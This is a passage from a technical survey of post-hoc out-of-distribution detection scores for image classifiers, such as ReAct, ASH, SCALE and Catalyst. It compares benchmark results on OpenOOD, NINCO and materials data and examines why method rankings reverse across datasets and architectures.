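ASH-S and SCALE use the same multipliers, but SCALE separates the inputs more clearly. The pruning in ASH-S removes 4 of the flat input's 10 units of activation and only 2 from the peaked input, which offsets much of the benefit of the flat input's larger multiplier.

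Multiplying all the features by one positive number also keeps the logits in the same order, apart from the effect of the bias, which SCALE doesn't multiply. Xu and colleagues measured an ImageNet accuracy of 76.18% both with and without SCALE.

Scaling also changes what the energy score measures. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the largest logit makes up a growing share of the energy as the multiplier grows. On a ResNet-50, it made up 97.6% of the energy for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both afterwards. If we ignore the bias, the SCALE score is thus almost exactly exp(r) times the largest logit. Taking the logarithm, which doesn't change the ranking, gives

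log S(x) ≈ r + log(largest logit)

So SCALE in effect takes the logarithm of MaxLogit and adds a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. Like ViM, it combines two signals, but it needs no training data to do so.

### The original results

Most of these papers used the same networks and datasets. The ImageNet columns below show results for a ResNet-50 on the same four OOD datasets as the ReAct results above. The CIFAR columns show results for a DenseNet-101, another convolutional network, averaged over the six OOD datasets from the original tests of the energy score. All values are percentages.

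| Method | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 | 86.17 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 92.95 | 26.45 | 62.27 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 90.77 | 20.83 | 49.72 |
| ASH-P | 50.32 | 89.04 | 23.45 | 64.53 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 95.06 | 20.23 | 48.73 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 95.12 | 15.05 | 41.40 |
| SCALE | 20.05 | 95.71 | 12.57 | 38.99 |

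SCALE had the best average everywhere, but not the best result on every dataset. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, ASH-S was slightly better on Textures (FPR95 of 11.93% against 12.93%), although the caption of Xu and colleagues' table describes SCALE as better on all the datasets.

These figures were obtained with different percentiles. On ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues used 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. In the same order, they used 90, 95 and 95 on CIFAR-10, and 80, 85 and 90 on CIFAR-100. ASH-S was less sensitive to this setting than ReAct. On ImageNet, the FPR95 of ASH-S stayed between 22.80% and 26.59% at every percentile they tried from 80 to 95, and reached 40.49% at 99.

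Xu and colleagues also ran the OpenOOD v1.5 tests on a ResNet-50, setting the percentile to 85 for both ASH-S and SCALE. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 / 76.02 | 51.47 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 68.56 / 75.89 | 38.40 / 89.47 |
| ReAct | 66.75 / 77.38 | 26.31 / 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 / 79.63 | 16.86 / 96.47 |
| SCALE | 59.76 / 81.36 | 16.53 / 96.53 |

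The edits help far more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD images. SCALE cut energy's far-OOD FPR95 by more than half but still accepted about 60% of the near-OOD images, and ReAct accepted slightly more near-OOD images than MSP did. SCALE clearly beat ASH-S only on near-OOD images. The two were practically tied on the easier far-OOD images, so leaving out the pruning made little difference there on this test bed.

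### SCALE's account of why scaling helps and pruning hurts

Xu and colleagues start from the same kind of model as ReAct. The features of ID and OOD images follow two rectified Gaussians, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ before the rectification. The crucial assumption is that μ/σ is larger for ID images. Xu and colleagues then prove that, for a range of percentiles, the top features hold a smaller share of the total activation in ID images:

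Q_p/Q for ID < Q_p/Q for OOD

Since r is the inverse of this share, ID images get a larger r and a larger multiplier. Suppose μ/σ is 1 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images. With many features and a percentile of 85, r is about 2.83 for ID images and 2.26 for OOD images, and the multipliers are about 17 and 10.

Pruning has the opposite effect. The fraction of the activation it removes, 1 − Q_p/Q, is larger for ID images, so it lowers their scores more. When Xu and colleagues tested the two operations separately on ImageNet, AUROC rose with scaling alone and fell with pruning alone as the percentile increased to 85. ASH-S scored between the two.

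The published proof relies on rough approximations, but within the model one can show exactly that r increases with μ/σ at any percentile whose cut-off is above zero. The model is less good at explaining which percentile works best. Xu and colleagues link this to a factor C(p) that must be large enough for the result to hold, and they say that C(p) starts to fall at around the 95th percentile. By their own formula, however, it never falls, and it rises from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th. They also suggest, more convincingly, that r becomes unreliable at the 95th percentile because Q_p then depends on only about 100 of the 2,048 features.

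The assumption about μ/σ is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues support it with measurements on ImageNet, but Guglielmo and Masana found that it fails in three of OpenOOD's four main set-ups. The meaning of r also depends on the activations being rectified, because negative features can cancel positive ones in the sums.

### Does pruning really hurt?

Several results contradict the claim that pruning small features harms detection. ASH-P only prunes, and it beat plain energy in all four columns of the results table. It also beat energy in Guglielmo and Masana's tests of a ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD datasets, with an average AUROC of 85.44% compared with 84.03%.

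Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, a paper by a different group from the one behind SCALE, reach the opposite conclusion about pruning from theory. They looked for the function g of a single activation that widens the gap between the ID and OOD averages as much as possible, with a penalty for changing the ID activations. The solution is

g(h) = h + λ(1 − p_out(h)/p_in(h))

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the activation on ID and OOD data, and λ sets how much change to allow. The function raises values that are more common in ID data and lowers those that are more common in OOD data. When the VRA team estimated the densities for an ImageNet network, the best function lowered both very small and very large activations and raised those in between.

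No one knows p_out in practice, so the method, also called VRA, uses a simple approximation that sets activations below one threshold to zero and caps those above another. This gave an FPR95 of 25.49% on the ImageNet test bed, compared with 31.43% for ReAct, which only caps high activations. A version that also adds a constant to the activations between the two thresholds reached 23.31%.

The disagreement may arise because the methods prune differently. VRA applies the same thresholds, taken from the ID data, to every image, while ASH and the SCALE analysis use a percentile of each image's own features. In the example, removing everything below 1.5 takes 2 units from the peaked input and nothing from the flat one, which leaves the flat input ahead, 10 to 8. Removing the lower half of each input left the peaked one ahead, 8 to 6.

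By the same reasoning, scaling should work badly with a fixed threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1.5, the flat input loses nothing, so its r is only 1 and its multiplier is 2.72, against 3.49 for the peaked input. ASH-S then gives 27.2 for the flat input and 27.9 for the peaked one, so the flat input no longer scores higher. When Djurisic and colleagues fixed the ASH-S threshold at the 90th percentile using training data, FPR95 rose from 22.80% to 54.74%.

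This doesn't explain why ASH-P helps, since ASH-P sets its threshold at a percentile of each image's own activations. The example and the SCALE analysis both treat a logit as if it were proportional to the total activation, but real weights vary in size and sign. Small features can add up to a large share of the activation and still contribute little but noise to the logit, as DICE argues for unimportant weights. Pruning these features could help even if it removes more activation from ID images than from OOD images.

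### Can ReAct and SCALE both be right?

ReAct and SCALE seem to explain large activations in opposite ways. ReAct shrinks them because they make OOD images look like ID images. SCALE enlarges every activation, including the unusually large ones, and justifies this by saying that ID images produce stronger responses.

The two models overlap. In ReAct's model, OOD features have the same μ as ID features but a larger spread, so their μ/σ is lower, which is what SCALE assumes. Kim and colleagues make a similar connection, pointing out that r falls when the activation is concentrated in a few large features, the pattern ReAct reported for OOD images. Both methods therefore score inputs with evenly spread activation as more in-distribution, including the flat input in the example.

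ReAct and SCALE differ in how they treat overall size. Doubling the peaked input to (10, 6, 2, 2) leaves r at 1.25, because r depends only on proportions, but it doubles the SCALE score to 69.8, which is higher than the flat input's 52.9. ReAct caps the doubled input to (3, 3, 2, 2), so it scores the same as the flat input. SCALE can therefore accept an OOD image with very large, uneven features, while ReAct limits how much any one feature can add to the score.

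The ASH experiments allow a rough test of the two ideas. If ASH-S multiplied the surviving activations by r instead of exp(r), their sum would be Q_p · Q/Q_p = Q, the same total as before pruning. ASH-B also preserves the total, but makes all the survivors equal. Djurisic and colleagues report the following results for the ImageNet ResNet-50 with pruning at the 90th percentile.

| Treatment of the surviving 10% | Total activation afterwards | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
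|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by r | Q | 36.72 | 92.31 |
| Set all equal (ASH-B) | Q | 27.58 | 94.24 |
| Multiply by exp(r) (ASH-S) | exp(r) · Q_p | 22.80 | 95.12 |

The first two rows keep the same features and total, and differ only in whether the peaks remain. Levelling the peaks lowered FPR95 by about 9 points, which supports ReAct's explanation that peaks harm detection. The first and third rows differ only in the multiplier. The exponential multiplier lowered FPR95 by about 14 points, which supports SCALE's explanation that the ratio is informative. The two effects seem to overlap, though, since adding ReAct's cap to ASH-S gave an FPR95 of 24.88%, slightly worse than ASH-S alone.

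### Catalyst scales the score itself

A recent form of scaling leaves the features alone and multiplies the finished score. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, start one step earlier in the network, before a ResNet averages each channel's grid of activations into a single feature. The average says nothing about how much the activations vary across the grid or how high they peak. Catalyst computes one statistic for each channel, which can be the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. It caps each value at c, adds them up over the n channels, and multiplies an existing score S by the total:

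γ(x) = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, c)

S′(x) = γ(x) · S(x)

Here fᵢ is the statistic for channel i. As in ReAct, the cap stops a few extreme channels from dominating. If the statistic is the mean and c is 3, γ is 8 for the peaked example input and 10 for the flat one, so the energy scores become 80 and 100.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and the older group of four OOD datasets, Catalyst with the mean lowered energy's FPR95 from 57.48% to 28.42%. Applied to ReAct, it reached 17.02%, compared with 21.89% for SCALE in the same experiments. This difference of 4.87 percentage points is the 22.25% relative reduction reported in the abstract.

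The ResNet-50 result doesn't support Hassan and colleagues' explanation that the gains come from information the averaging step discards. The version that did best there uses the mean of each channel, which is the ordinary penultimate feature that ReAct already uses. The explanation fits better for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where Catalyst with ReAct had an FPR95 of 13.19% using the maximum and 19.88% using the mean, against 21.05% for SCALE.

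Hassan and colleagues also tried adding γ to the score instead of multiplying. At its best, adding worked about as well, but on the ResNet-50 the cap had to be at or below the 1st percentile of the ID values, probably because a sum over 2,048 channels would otherwise outweigh the energy score. When γ uses the mean and ReAct uses the same cap, adding γ is equivalent to adding 1 to every weight in the last layer, which is a larger version of the adjustment that had helped in the ReAct paper.

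The tests of Catalyst have the same gaps as those of its predecessors. Hassan and colleagues used only convolutional networks and left transformers for future work. They didn't use the OpenOOD test sets, objecting that these omit difficult datasets and allow tuning on OOD images. On the one near-OOD task they report, separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE.

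Their experiments also show how much the older scores can vary between implementations. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and the same six OOD datasets, they measured an FPR95 of 22.41% for energy and 19.88% for SCALE, a reduction of 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues reported 26.55% and 12.57%, a reduction of 14 points.

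## Does the ranking hold from one dataset to another?

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the scores, so the people proposing a method also chose its test sets. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) instead compared three older scores on a fixed list of datasets with a single architecture.

### Three scores on sixteen pairs of datasets

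They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The OOD images came from the other two and from TinyImageNet, LSUN, CelebA and STL-10, a set of everyday objects. They excluded pairs with many shared classes, which left 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They allowed no tuning on OOD images, so ODIN used a fixed temperature, Mahalanobis distance used only the last features, and neither method changed the pixels. They repeated everything with a tenth of the training images. The table counts the pairs on which the first score had the better AUROC.

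| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No score won every pair, and Mahalanobis distance went from usually beating ODIN to usually losing to it. Some of these wins mean little, because the two scores were never more than 1.2 points apart on the six pairs with an SVHN network. On other pairs, using fewer training images changed the result substantially. With LSUN as the OOD images for CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance led ODIN by 86.9% to 84.7% with all the training images, but trailed by 50.9% to 68.4% with a tenth of them. The opposite happened with SVHN as the OOD images for CIFAR-10, where ODIN led by 95.7% to 95.1% with all the images, but trailed by 55.5% to 89.7% with a tenth of them.

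Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. They also tested their own distance score, which needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the images and on 10 with a tenth of them, which supports their explanation. But the networks also got worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, so the features had changed along with the estimate of their covariance.

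The choice of OOD sets also helped Mahalanobis distance. Six of the 16 pairs use shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because visible artifacts make the images too easy to detect. With the full training data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on all six. On the other ten pairs, it beat ODIN on six with the full training data and on two with a tenth of it. The ranking therefore still changes with less training data, but Mahalanobis distance starts with a much smaller lead.

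Tuning both methods' settings on OOD images didn't remove the problem either. With tuning, Mahalanobis distance won 11 pairs using all the training images and 6 using a tenth of them.

### Why no order can be universal

Two small artificial datasets in the same paper show how such reversals arise. Each has two ID classes of points in a plane. MSP comes from a linear classifier, and the distance score is the negative of the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly.

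In the first dataset, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). The class boundary runs between the clusters, so the OOD points are on the same side as the second class but much farther from the boundary. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from its boundary, so MSP scores every OOD point higher than every ID point and gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance score gets 100%.

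In the second dataset, most ID points are spread around two large circles centred at (−5, −5) and (8, 8). The first class also has six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8), and the OOD points lie around (0, 0), close to the boundary. MSP gives the OOD points low confidence and gets 100%. The distance score gets only 32.5%, because a typical OOD point is about 1.1 from the stray group, while the training points on the first circle are so spread out that a test point there is at least 1.7 from the nearest one.

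The failure in the second example is specific to the nearest-point version of the distance score, which a few outliers can mislead, so it is weaker evidence against distance scores in general than it looks. When Tajwar and colleagues instead averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and took the smallest average, the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%.

Rankings can change between datasets because AUROC is an average over the OOD set. Each OOD image contributes the share of ID images that score higher than it does. If score B gives a higher share than score A on even one kind of OOD image, a test set made up of that kind will put B ahead. Two scores that use different information will almost always each do better on some images, so a ranking can hold only for a particular range of images. This argument doesn't establish how often the ranking changes on the datasets that researchers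 actually use.

### Six scores on the OpenOOD datasets

OpenOOD v1.5 gives a better idea of whether the ranking holds across datasets. The table shows AUROC in percent for six scores, with the best result in bold where all six values are present. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s on each of the first three ID datasets, and the number after ± is the standard deviation over those runs. For ImageNet they used a single ready-made ResNet-50, so those results have no standard deviation. A dash marks a missing value.

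| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | **90.64 ± 0.20** | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 75.27 ± 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | **93.48 ± 0.24** | 90.42 ± 1.41 | 78.49 ± 2.58 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | – | 74.98 ± 0.13 | – | – |
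| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | **82.40 ± 0.17** | 81.70 ± 0.62 | 80.39 ± 0.49 | 80.58 ± 0.66 |
| ImageNet-200, near | **83.34 ± 0.06** | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 78.68 ± 0.24 | 81.87 ± 0.98 | 82.38 ± 0.19 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 91.26 ± 0.19 | 92.31 ± 0.56 | **93.90 ± 0.27** |
| ImageNet, near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 71.10 | 72.08 | 77.38 | **78.17** |
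| ImageNet, far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 90.18 | 92.68 | 93.67 | **95.74** |

On near-OOD images, the ranking of the six scores on ImageNet is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on CIFAR-10. KNN is first on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet, and ASH moves from last to first. Of the 15 pairs of scores, 14 switch order. Only MSP and energy keep the same order, and they are nearly tied on both datasets.

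However, the architecture also changes between these two rows, and we don't know how much the ImageNet results would vary if the network were retrained. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 make a fairer comparison because both use a ResNet-18 and three training runs. Nine of the 15 pairs change order between these two datasets on near-OOD images, and nine on far-OOD images. Many of the gaps are small, so the next table lists only the reversals where the gap on each dataset is more than twice the sum of the two standard deviations. This rule is strict, but standard deviations from three runs are rough estimates.

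| Scores compared | Ahead on CIFAR-10 | Ahead on ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN and MSP, near | KNN by 2.61 points | MSP by 1.77 |
| KNN and energy, near | KNN by 3.06 | Energy by 0.93 |
| KNN and ASH, near | KNN by 15.37 | ASH by 0.81 |
| ViM and ASH, near | ViM by 13.41 | ASH by 3.70 |
| ViM and ASH, far | ViM by 14.99 | ASH by 2.64 |
| Energy and ASH, far | Energy by 12.72 | ASH by 3.04 |
| MSP and ASH, far | MSP by 12.24 | ASH by 3.77 |

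Seven of the 18 reversals pass, and all seven involve KNN or ASH. The other 11, including all those involving ReAct, could be due to chance differences between training runs.

Both the ID and the OOD images differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but the benchmark also lets us change the ID dataset alone. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share the same architecture and the same four far-OOD datasets. MSP beats ASH by 12.24 points on CIFAR-10 and loses to it by 2.82 on CIFAR-100, and both gaps pass the test. Changing the ID dataset is therefore enough to reverse a ranking. But it doesn't fully explain ASH's collapse on CIFAR-10, because all three versions of ASH had a better FPR95 than energy on that dataset in Djurisic and colleagues' own tests, which used a DenseNet-101 and different OOD images.

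Changing only the OOD images can also change the ranking. On the same three ImageNet-200 networks, MSP is the best of the six scores on near-OOD images and the worst on far-OOD images. The reversals between MSP and each of energy, KNN, ViM and ASH pass the test.

Some orderings do hold across datasets. Energy, KNN and ViM all beat MSP on far-OOD images in all four test beds, although energy's lead on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs. None of the five newer scores beats MSP on near-OOD images in all four. MSP with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, gives the most consistent improvement in the benchmark, though a very small one. It beats plain MSP in all eight rows, by 0.06 to 2.33 points.

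Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best, and think this is partly because earlier papers tested their methods inconsistently. They charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers and found no common pattern. A score designed and tuned on one group of datasets may work best on that group.

### When the OOD images show ID classes

A ranking can also change because some of the test images treated as OOD are in fact in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and counted those that contained an object from an ImageNet class, ignoring the unclear ones. The share was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species (a large collection of wildlife photographs) and 41.6% for SSB-Hard.

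Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases the category doesn't overlap, but an ImageNet object appears in the picture. Photographs labelled "striped" in Textures often show a zebra, and photographs of table knives can include a plate.

SSB-Hard matters most here because it makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet. Suppose a perfect detector gives the 41.6% of SSB-Hard images that contain ImageNet objects the same distribution of scores as other ID images. Each of them then has a 50% chance of outscoring a random ID image, so the best possible AUROC on SSB-Hard is about 100 − 41.6/2 = 79.2%. The detector would also accept 95% of those images, for an FPR95 of 39.5%. Some apparent failures of near-OOD detection are therefore errors in the test set, and a score can even improve its results by rejecting ordinary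 ImageNet objects in unusual surroundings.

Better networks can score worse in this way. Given a photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges, a ViT confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A ResNet-50's top prediction was a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a success.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the images with ImageNet objects from four of the sets and compared MSP with Mahalanobis distance on a ViT. FPR95 fell for both scores on every set, but always more for Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty images had made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was. On Species, they report a gain of 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for MSP.

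The NINCO dataset also produced a different ranking from the older sets. For a ViT pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, ViM ranked first on the older sets and relative Mahalanobis distance sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance ranked first and relative Mahalanobis distance second. NINCO contains different kinds of objects as well as cleaner images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning.

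Averaging over NINCO's 64 classes also hides large differences between them. On the same ViT, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, far better than MSP's 51.9%. Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the images of rosybells, a flowering plant, while MSP accepted 65%. But on high heels, Mahalanobis distance accepted 79.8% and MSP only 46.5%. Both scores accepted nearly every photograph of a Galápagos fur seal, which the network tends to classify as a sea lion. If NINCO had contained more shoes and fewer plants, MSP might have had the better average.

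### Black images and stripes

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain colours, stripes and several kinds of noise. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on their code, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some of these images could occur in real use, since a camera fault or a covered lens could produce a black image.

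Some of the scores that did best on photographs did badly here. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. The ranking also changes with the type of synthetic image. On a ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance still accepted every black image, but it accepted none of the images with horizontal stripes, while MSP accepted 13.5% of them.

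Scores based on the cosine similarity between an image's feature vector and the class means were more reliable, failing several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, so an image can't score well just because that vector is short.

### Few detectors beat MSP consistently

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven scores, including MSP but not ASH, on NINCO with the same 26 networks. The following table shows the number of networks on which each score had a better average than MSP over NINCO's classes.

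| Score | Better FPR95 than MSP | Better AUROC than MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to class means | 23 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Relative cosine (softmax of the similarities) | 23 | 25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 | 26 |
| ViM | 17 | 22 |
| MaxLogit | 16 | 6 |
| KL matching | 16 | 20 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 | 22 |
| ReAct | 14 | 6 |
| Energy | 11 | 5 |
| KNN | 10 | 13 |

By FPR95, only the two cosine scores and relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on more than two thirds of the networks. Mahalanobis distance and ViM look much better by AUROC, while energy, ReAct and MaxLogit look much worse. The claim that most newer scores don't reliably beat MSP is therefore best supported for energy, ReAct and KNN, which do poorly by both measures. ReAct may have done worse because Bitterwolf and colleagues capped activations at the 99th percentile rather than the 90th, which had worked best in the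 original ImageNet tests.

How the network was trained explains part of the inconsistency. Energy had a better FPR95 than MSP on eight of the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, but on only one of the twelve with no pre-training. One possible reason is that energy depends on the level of the logits, which the usual training loss doesn't fix. Sensitivity to feature length may also make Mahalanobis distance perform worse, but it can't explain all the results in the table, because KNN ignores length and still had the worst record by FPR95.

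NINCO stays the same throughout this comparison, so the failures in the table come from the networks and not from a change of dataset.

### Beyond images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested post-hoc methods on graph neural networks that predict the properties of materials. These networks represent a crystal as a set of atoms connected to their neighbours. They predict numbers, such as a refractive index or a measure of stiffness, so there are no classes, and "OOD" needs another definition. Yu and colleagues divided the materials by composition or crystal structure, for example into oxides and everything else, and treated the larger group as ID and the smaller one as OOD. Five prediction tasks, four architectures and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable settings.

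The benchmark has 15 detectors, plus two classifiers trained on both ID and OOD materials to test whether the features contain any usable difference between the two. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 49.6% to 53.1%. The best, cosine similarity to the nearest training material, came first in about 55 of the 264 settings. KNN and ViM both averaged about 51%. ReAct and ASH, used only to edit the features before a distance score, averaged 51.2% and 51.6%. There are no class logits, so the benchmark reduces ViM to its residual and omits MSP and energy, which both need them.

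The two trained classifiers also scored about 50% on three of the five tasks, so the features seem to contain little information that any detector could use. A network can use rough quantities such as density to predict how strongly a material resists compression, and it may discard the details of composition that separate the two groups. On the other two tasks, refractive index and resistance to shearing, the classifiers reached about 60% and the best detector about 56%. Better detection scores could help on these two tasks, but not by much on average.

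A detector may not always need to flag these materials. In some settings the network predicted the OOD materials as well as the ID ones, so missing them did little harm. Where its errors were larger on OOD materials, the AUROC of the distance scores tended to rise with the gap in error.

The materials results show that success on images doesn't carry over to every kind of data. They don't show whether rankings reverse outside images as they do within them, because every score is close to 50%, which leaves hardly any ranking to reverse.

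## Does the ranking hold from one architecture to another?

The comparison of 26 networks on NINCO did not include ASH or SCALE. Guglielmo and Masana tested both, along with other ways of editing activations, on several pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over OpenOOD's two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

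| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no edit | 84.03 | 76.76 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 43.32 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 65.22 | 68.64 |

SCALE ranks first on the ResNet-50 but does worse than plain energy on the ViT. ReAct ranks fourth on the ResNet-50 but first on the other three networks. It is the only method here that beats energy on all four.

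ASH-S has an AUROC of 22.68% on the ViT, so a random OOD image scores as more in-distribution than a random ImageNet image about 77% of the time. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images also accepts 98.71% of the OOD images. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 77.32% on the ViT but lower it from 89.68% to 10.32% on the ResNet-50. A user would need OOD examples to discover that the sign was wrong on the ViT.

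Guglielmo and Masana tuned the existing methods on held-out OOD images and reported each at its best setting. At a percentile close to zero, ASH-P removes almost nothing, so it should nearly match energy's 72.35% on the ViT. Its reported result does not, so either the search didn't cover every setting or the held-out images were a poor guide.

### What goes wrong without a ReLU

SCALE and ASH-S multiply the features by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. After a ReLU, r is at least 1. Without a ReLU, negative features can make Q smaller than Q_p, or even negative.

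Suppose a network has four features and the predicted class has weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and no bias. With the percentile set to 50, Q_p is the sum of the two largest features. If the other logits are much lower, the energy score nearly equals the predicted class's logit.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (5, 3, −4, −6) | (6, 4, −1, −2) |
| Logit, no edit | 18 | 13 |
| r = Q/Q_p | −2/8 = −0.25 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
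| Multiplier exp(r) | 0.78 | 2.01 |
| Logit with SCALE | 14.0 | 26.2 |
| Logit with ASH-P | 8 | 10 |
| Logit with ASH-S | 6.2 | 20.1 |

Input A fits the class better than B because its last two features are strongly negative, where the class has negative weights. But those features also pull Q below zero, so SCALE shrinks A and enlarges B. Pruning reverses the order too, because it removes 10 of A's 18 units but only 3 of B's 13.

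Pruning seems to cause most of the performance loss on the ViT. ASH-P prunes without using the ratio, yet its AUROC of 22.32% is almost the same as ASH-S's. Guglielmo and Masana nevertheless attribute the failure of ASH-S to the ratio and list ASH-P as applicable to transformers.

The ratio also explains only part of SCALE's results. Much of SCALE's drop on the ViT comes from the energy score it builds on, which falls by almost 12 points between the ResNet-50 and the ViT. SCALE adds 6.4 points to energy on the ResNet-50 and subtracts 3.7 on the ViT. On ConvNeXt-B, which also has negative features, it adds 5.9. The largest loss, 17.7 points, is on EfficientNet-B0, whose activation function, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28. Many small negative values can still add up, but the size of the loss doesn't depend only on whether a network has negative features.

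*CORE* (2026) gives a related explanation for the failure of ASH. ASH relies on the sparse features that a ReLU produces by setting many values to zero. Transformers use LayerNorm, which spreads the activation more evenly. For each image, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each feature by learned amounts. Before the scaling and shifting, the features add up to zero, so in a network that applies LayerNorm just before its last layer, as a ViT does, Q mostly reflects the learned adjustments.

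*CORE* describes ASH as close to chance on a ViT. That fits ASH-B, at 52.57%, but not ASH-P and ASH-S, whose rankings are reversed. "ASH fails on transformers" can therefore mean either that the score barely separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs or that it separates them in the wrong order.

### The dividing line is not convolution

ASH-P does even worse on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, than on the ViT. Tests on several ResNets are therefore weak evidence about modern convolutional networks. Guglielmo and Masana took ten highly accurate ImageNet networks from a public leaderboard, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have penultimate features that are never negative.

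Hassan and colleagues defend testing Catalyst only on convolutional networks by arguing that competing papers do the same and that such networks, including ResNet and ConvNeXt, remain the default in practical vision systems. But ResNet and ConvNeXt differ in the property that matters for SCALE and ASH.

The *TriScore* experiments cover a wider range of architectures, with a ResNet-50, a RegNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. If their RegNet ends in a ReLU, as the leaderboard's does, the experiments may still not separate the effect of convolution from that of the ReLU.

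### SCALE's assumption often fails even with a ReLU

The theory behind SCALE requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation, μ/σ, to be higher for ID features than for OOD features. Guglielmo and Masana checked this on OpenOOD's four main set-ups, all of which use ResNets with rectified features. They measured μ/σ and also computed

Γ(p) = (Q_p/Q for OOD) − (Q_p/Q for ID)

at each percentile p. A positive Γ favours scaling and a negative one favours pruning. The condition on μ/σ failed in three of the four set-ups, and in those three Γ was negative at most percentiles.

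This undermines the explanation more than the method. Under the theory, pruning should beat scaling in those three set-ups. Here are the AUROCs in percent.

| ID dataset and network | Energy | ASH-P | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.47 | 85.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 80.34 | 81.29 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 88.02 | 90.29 |
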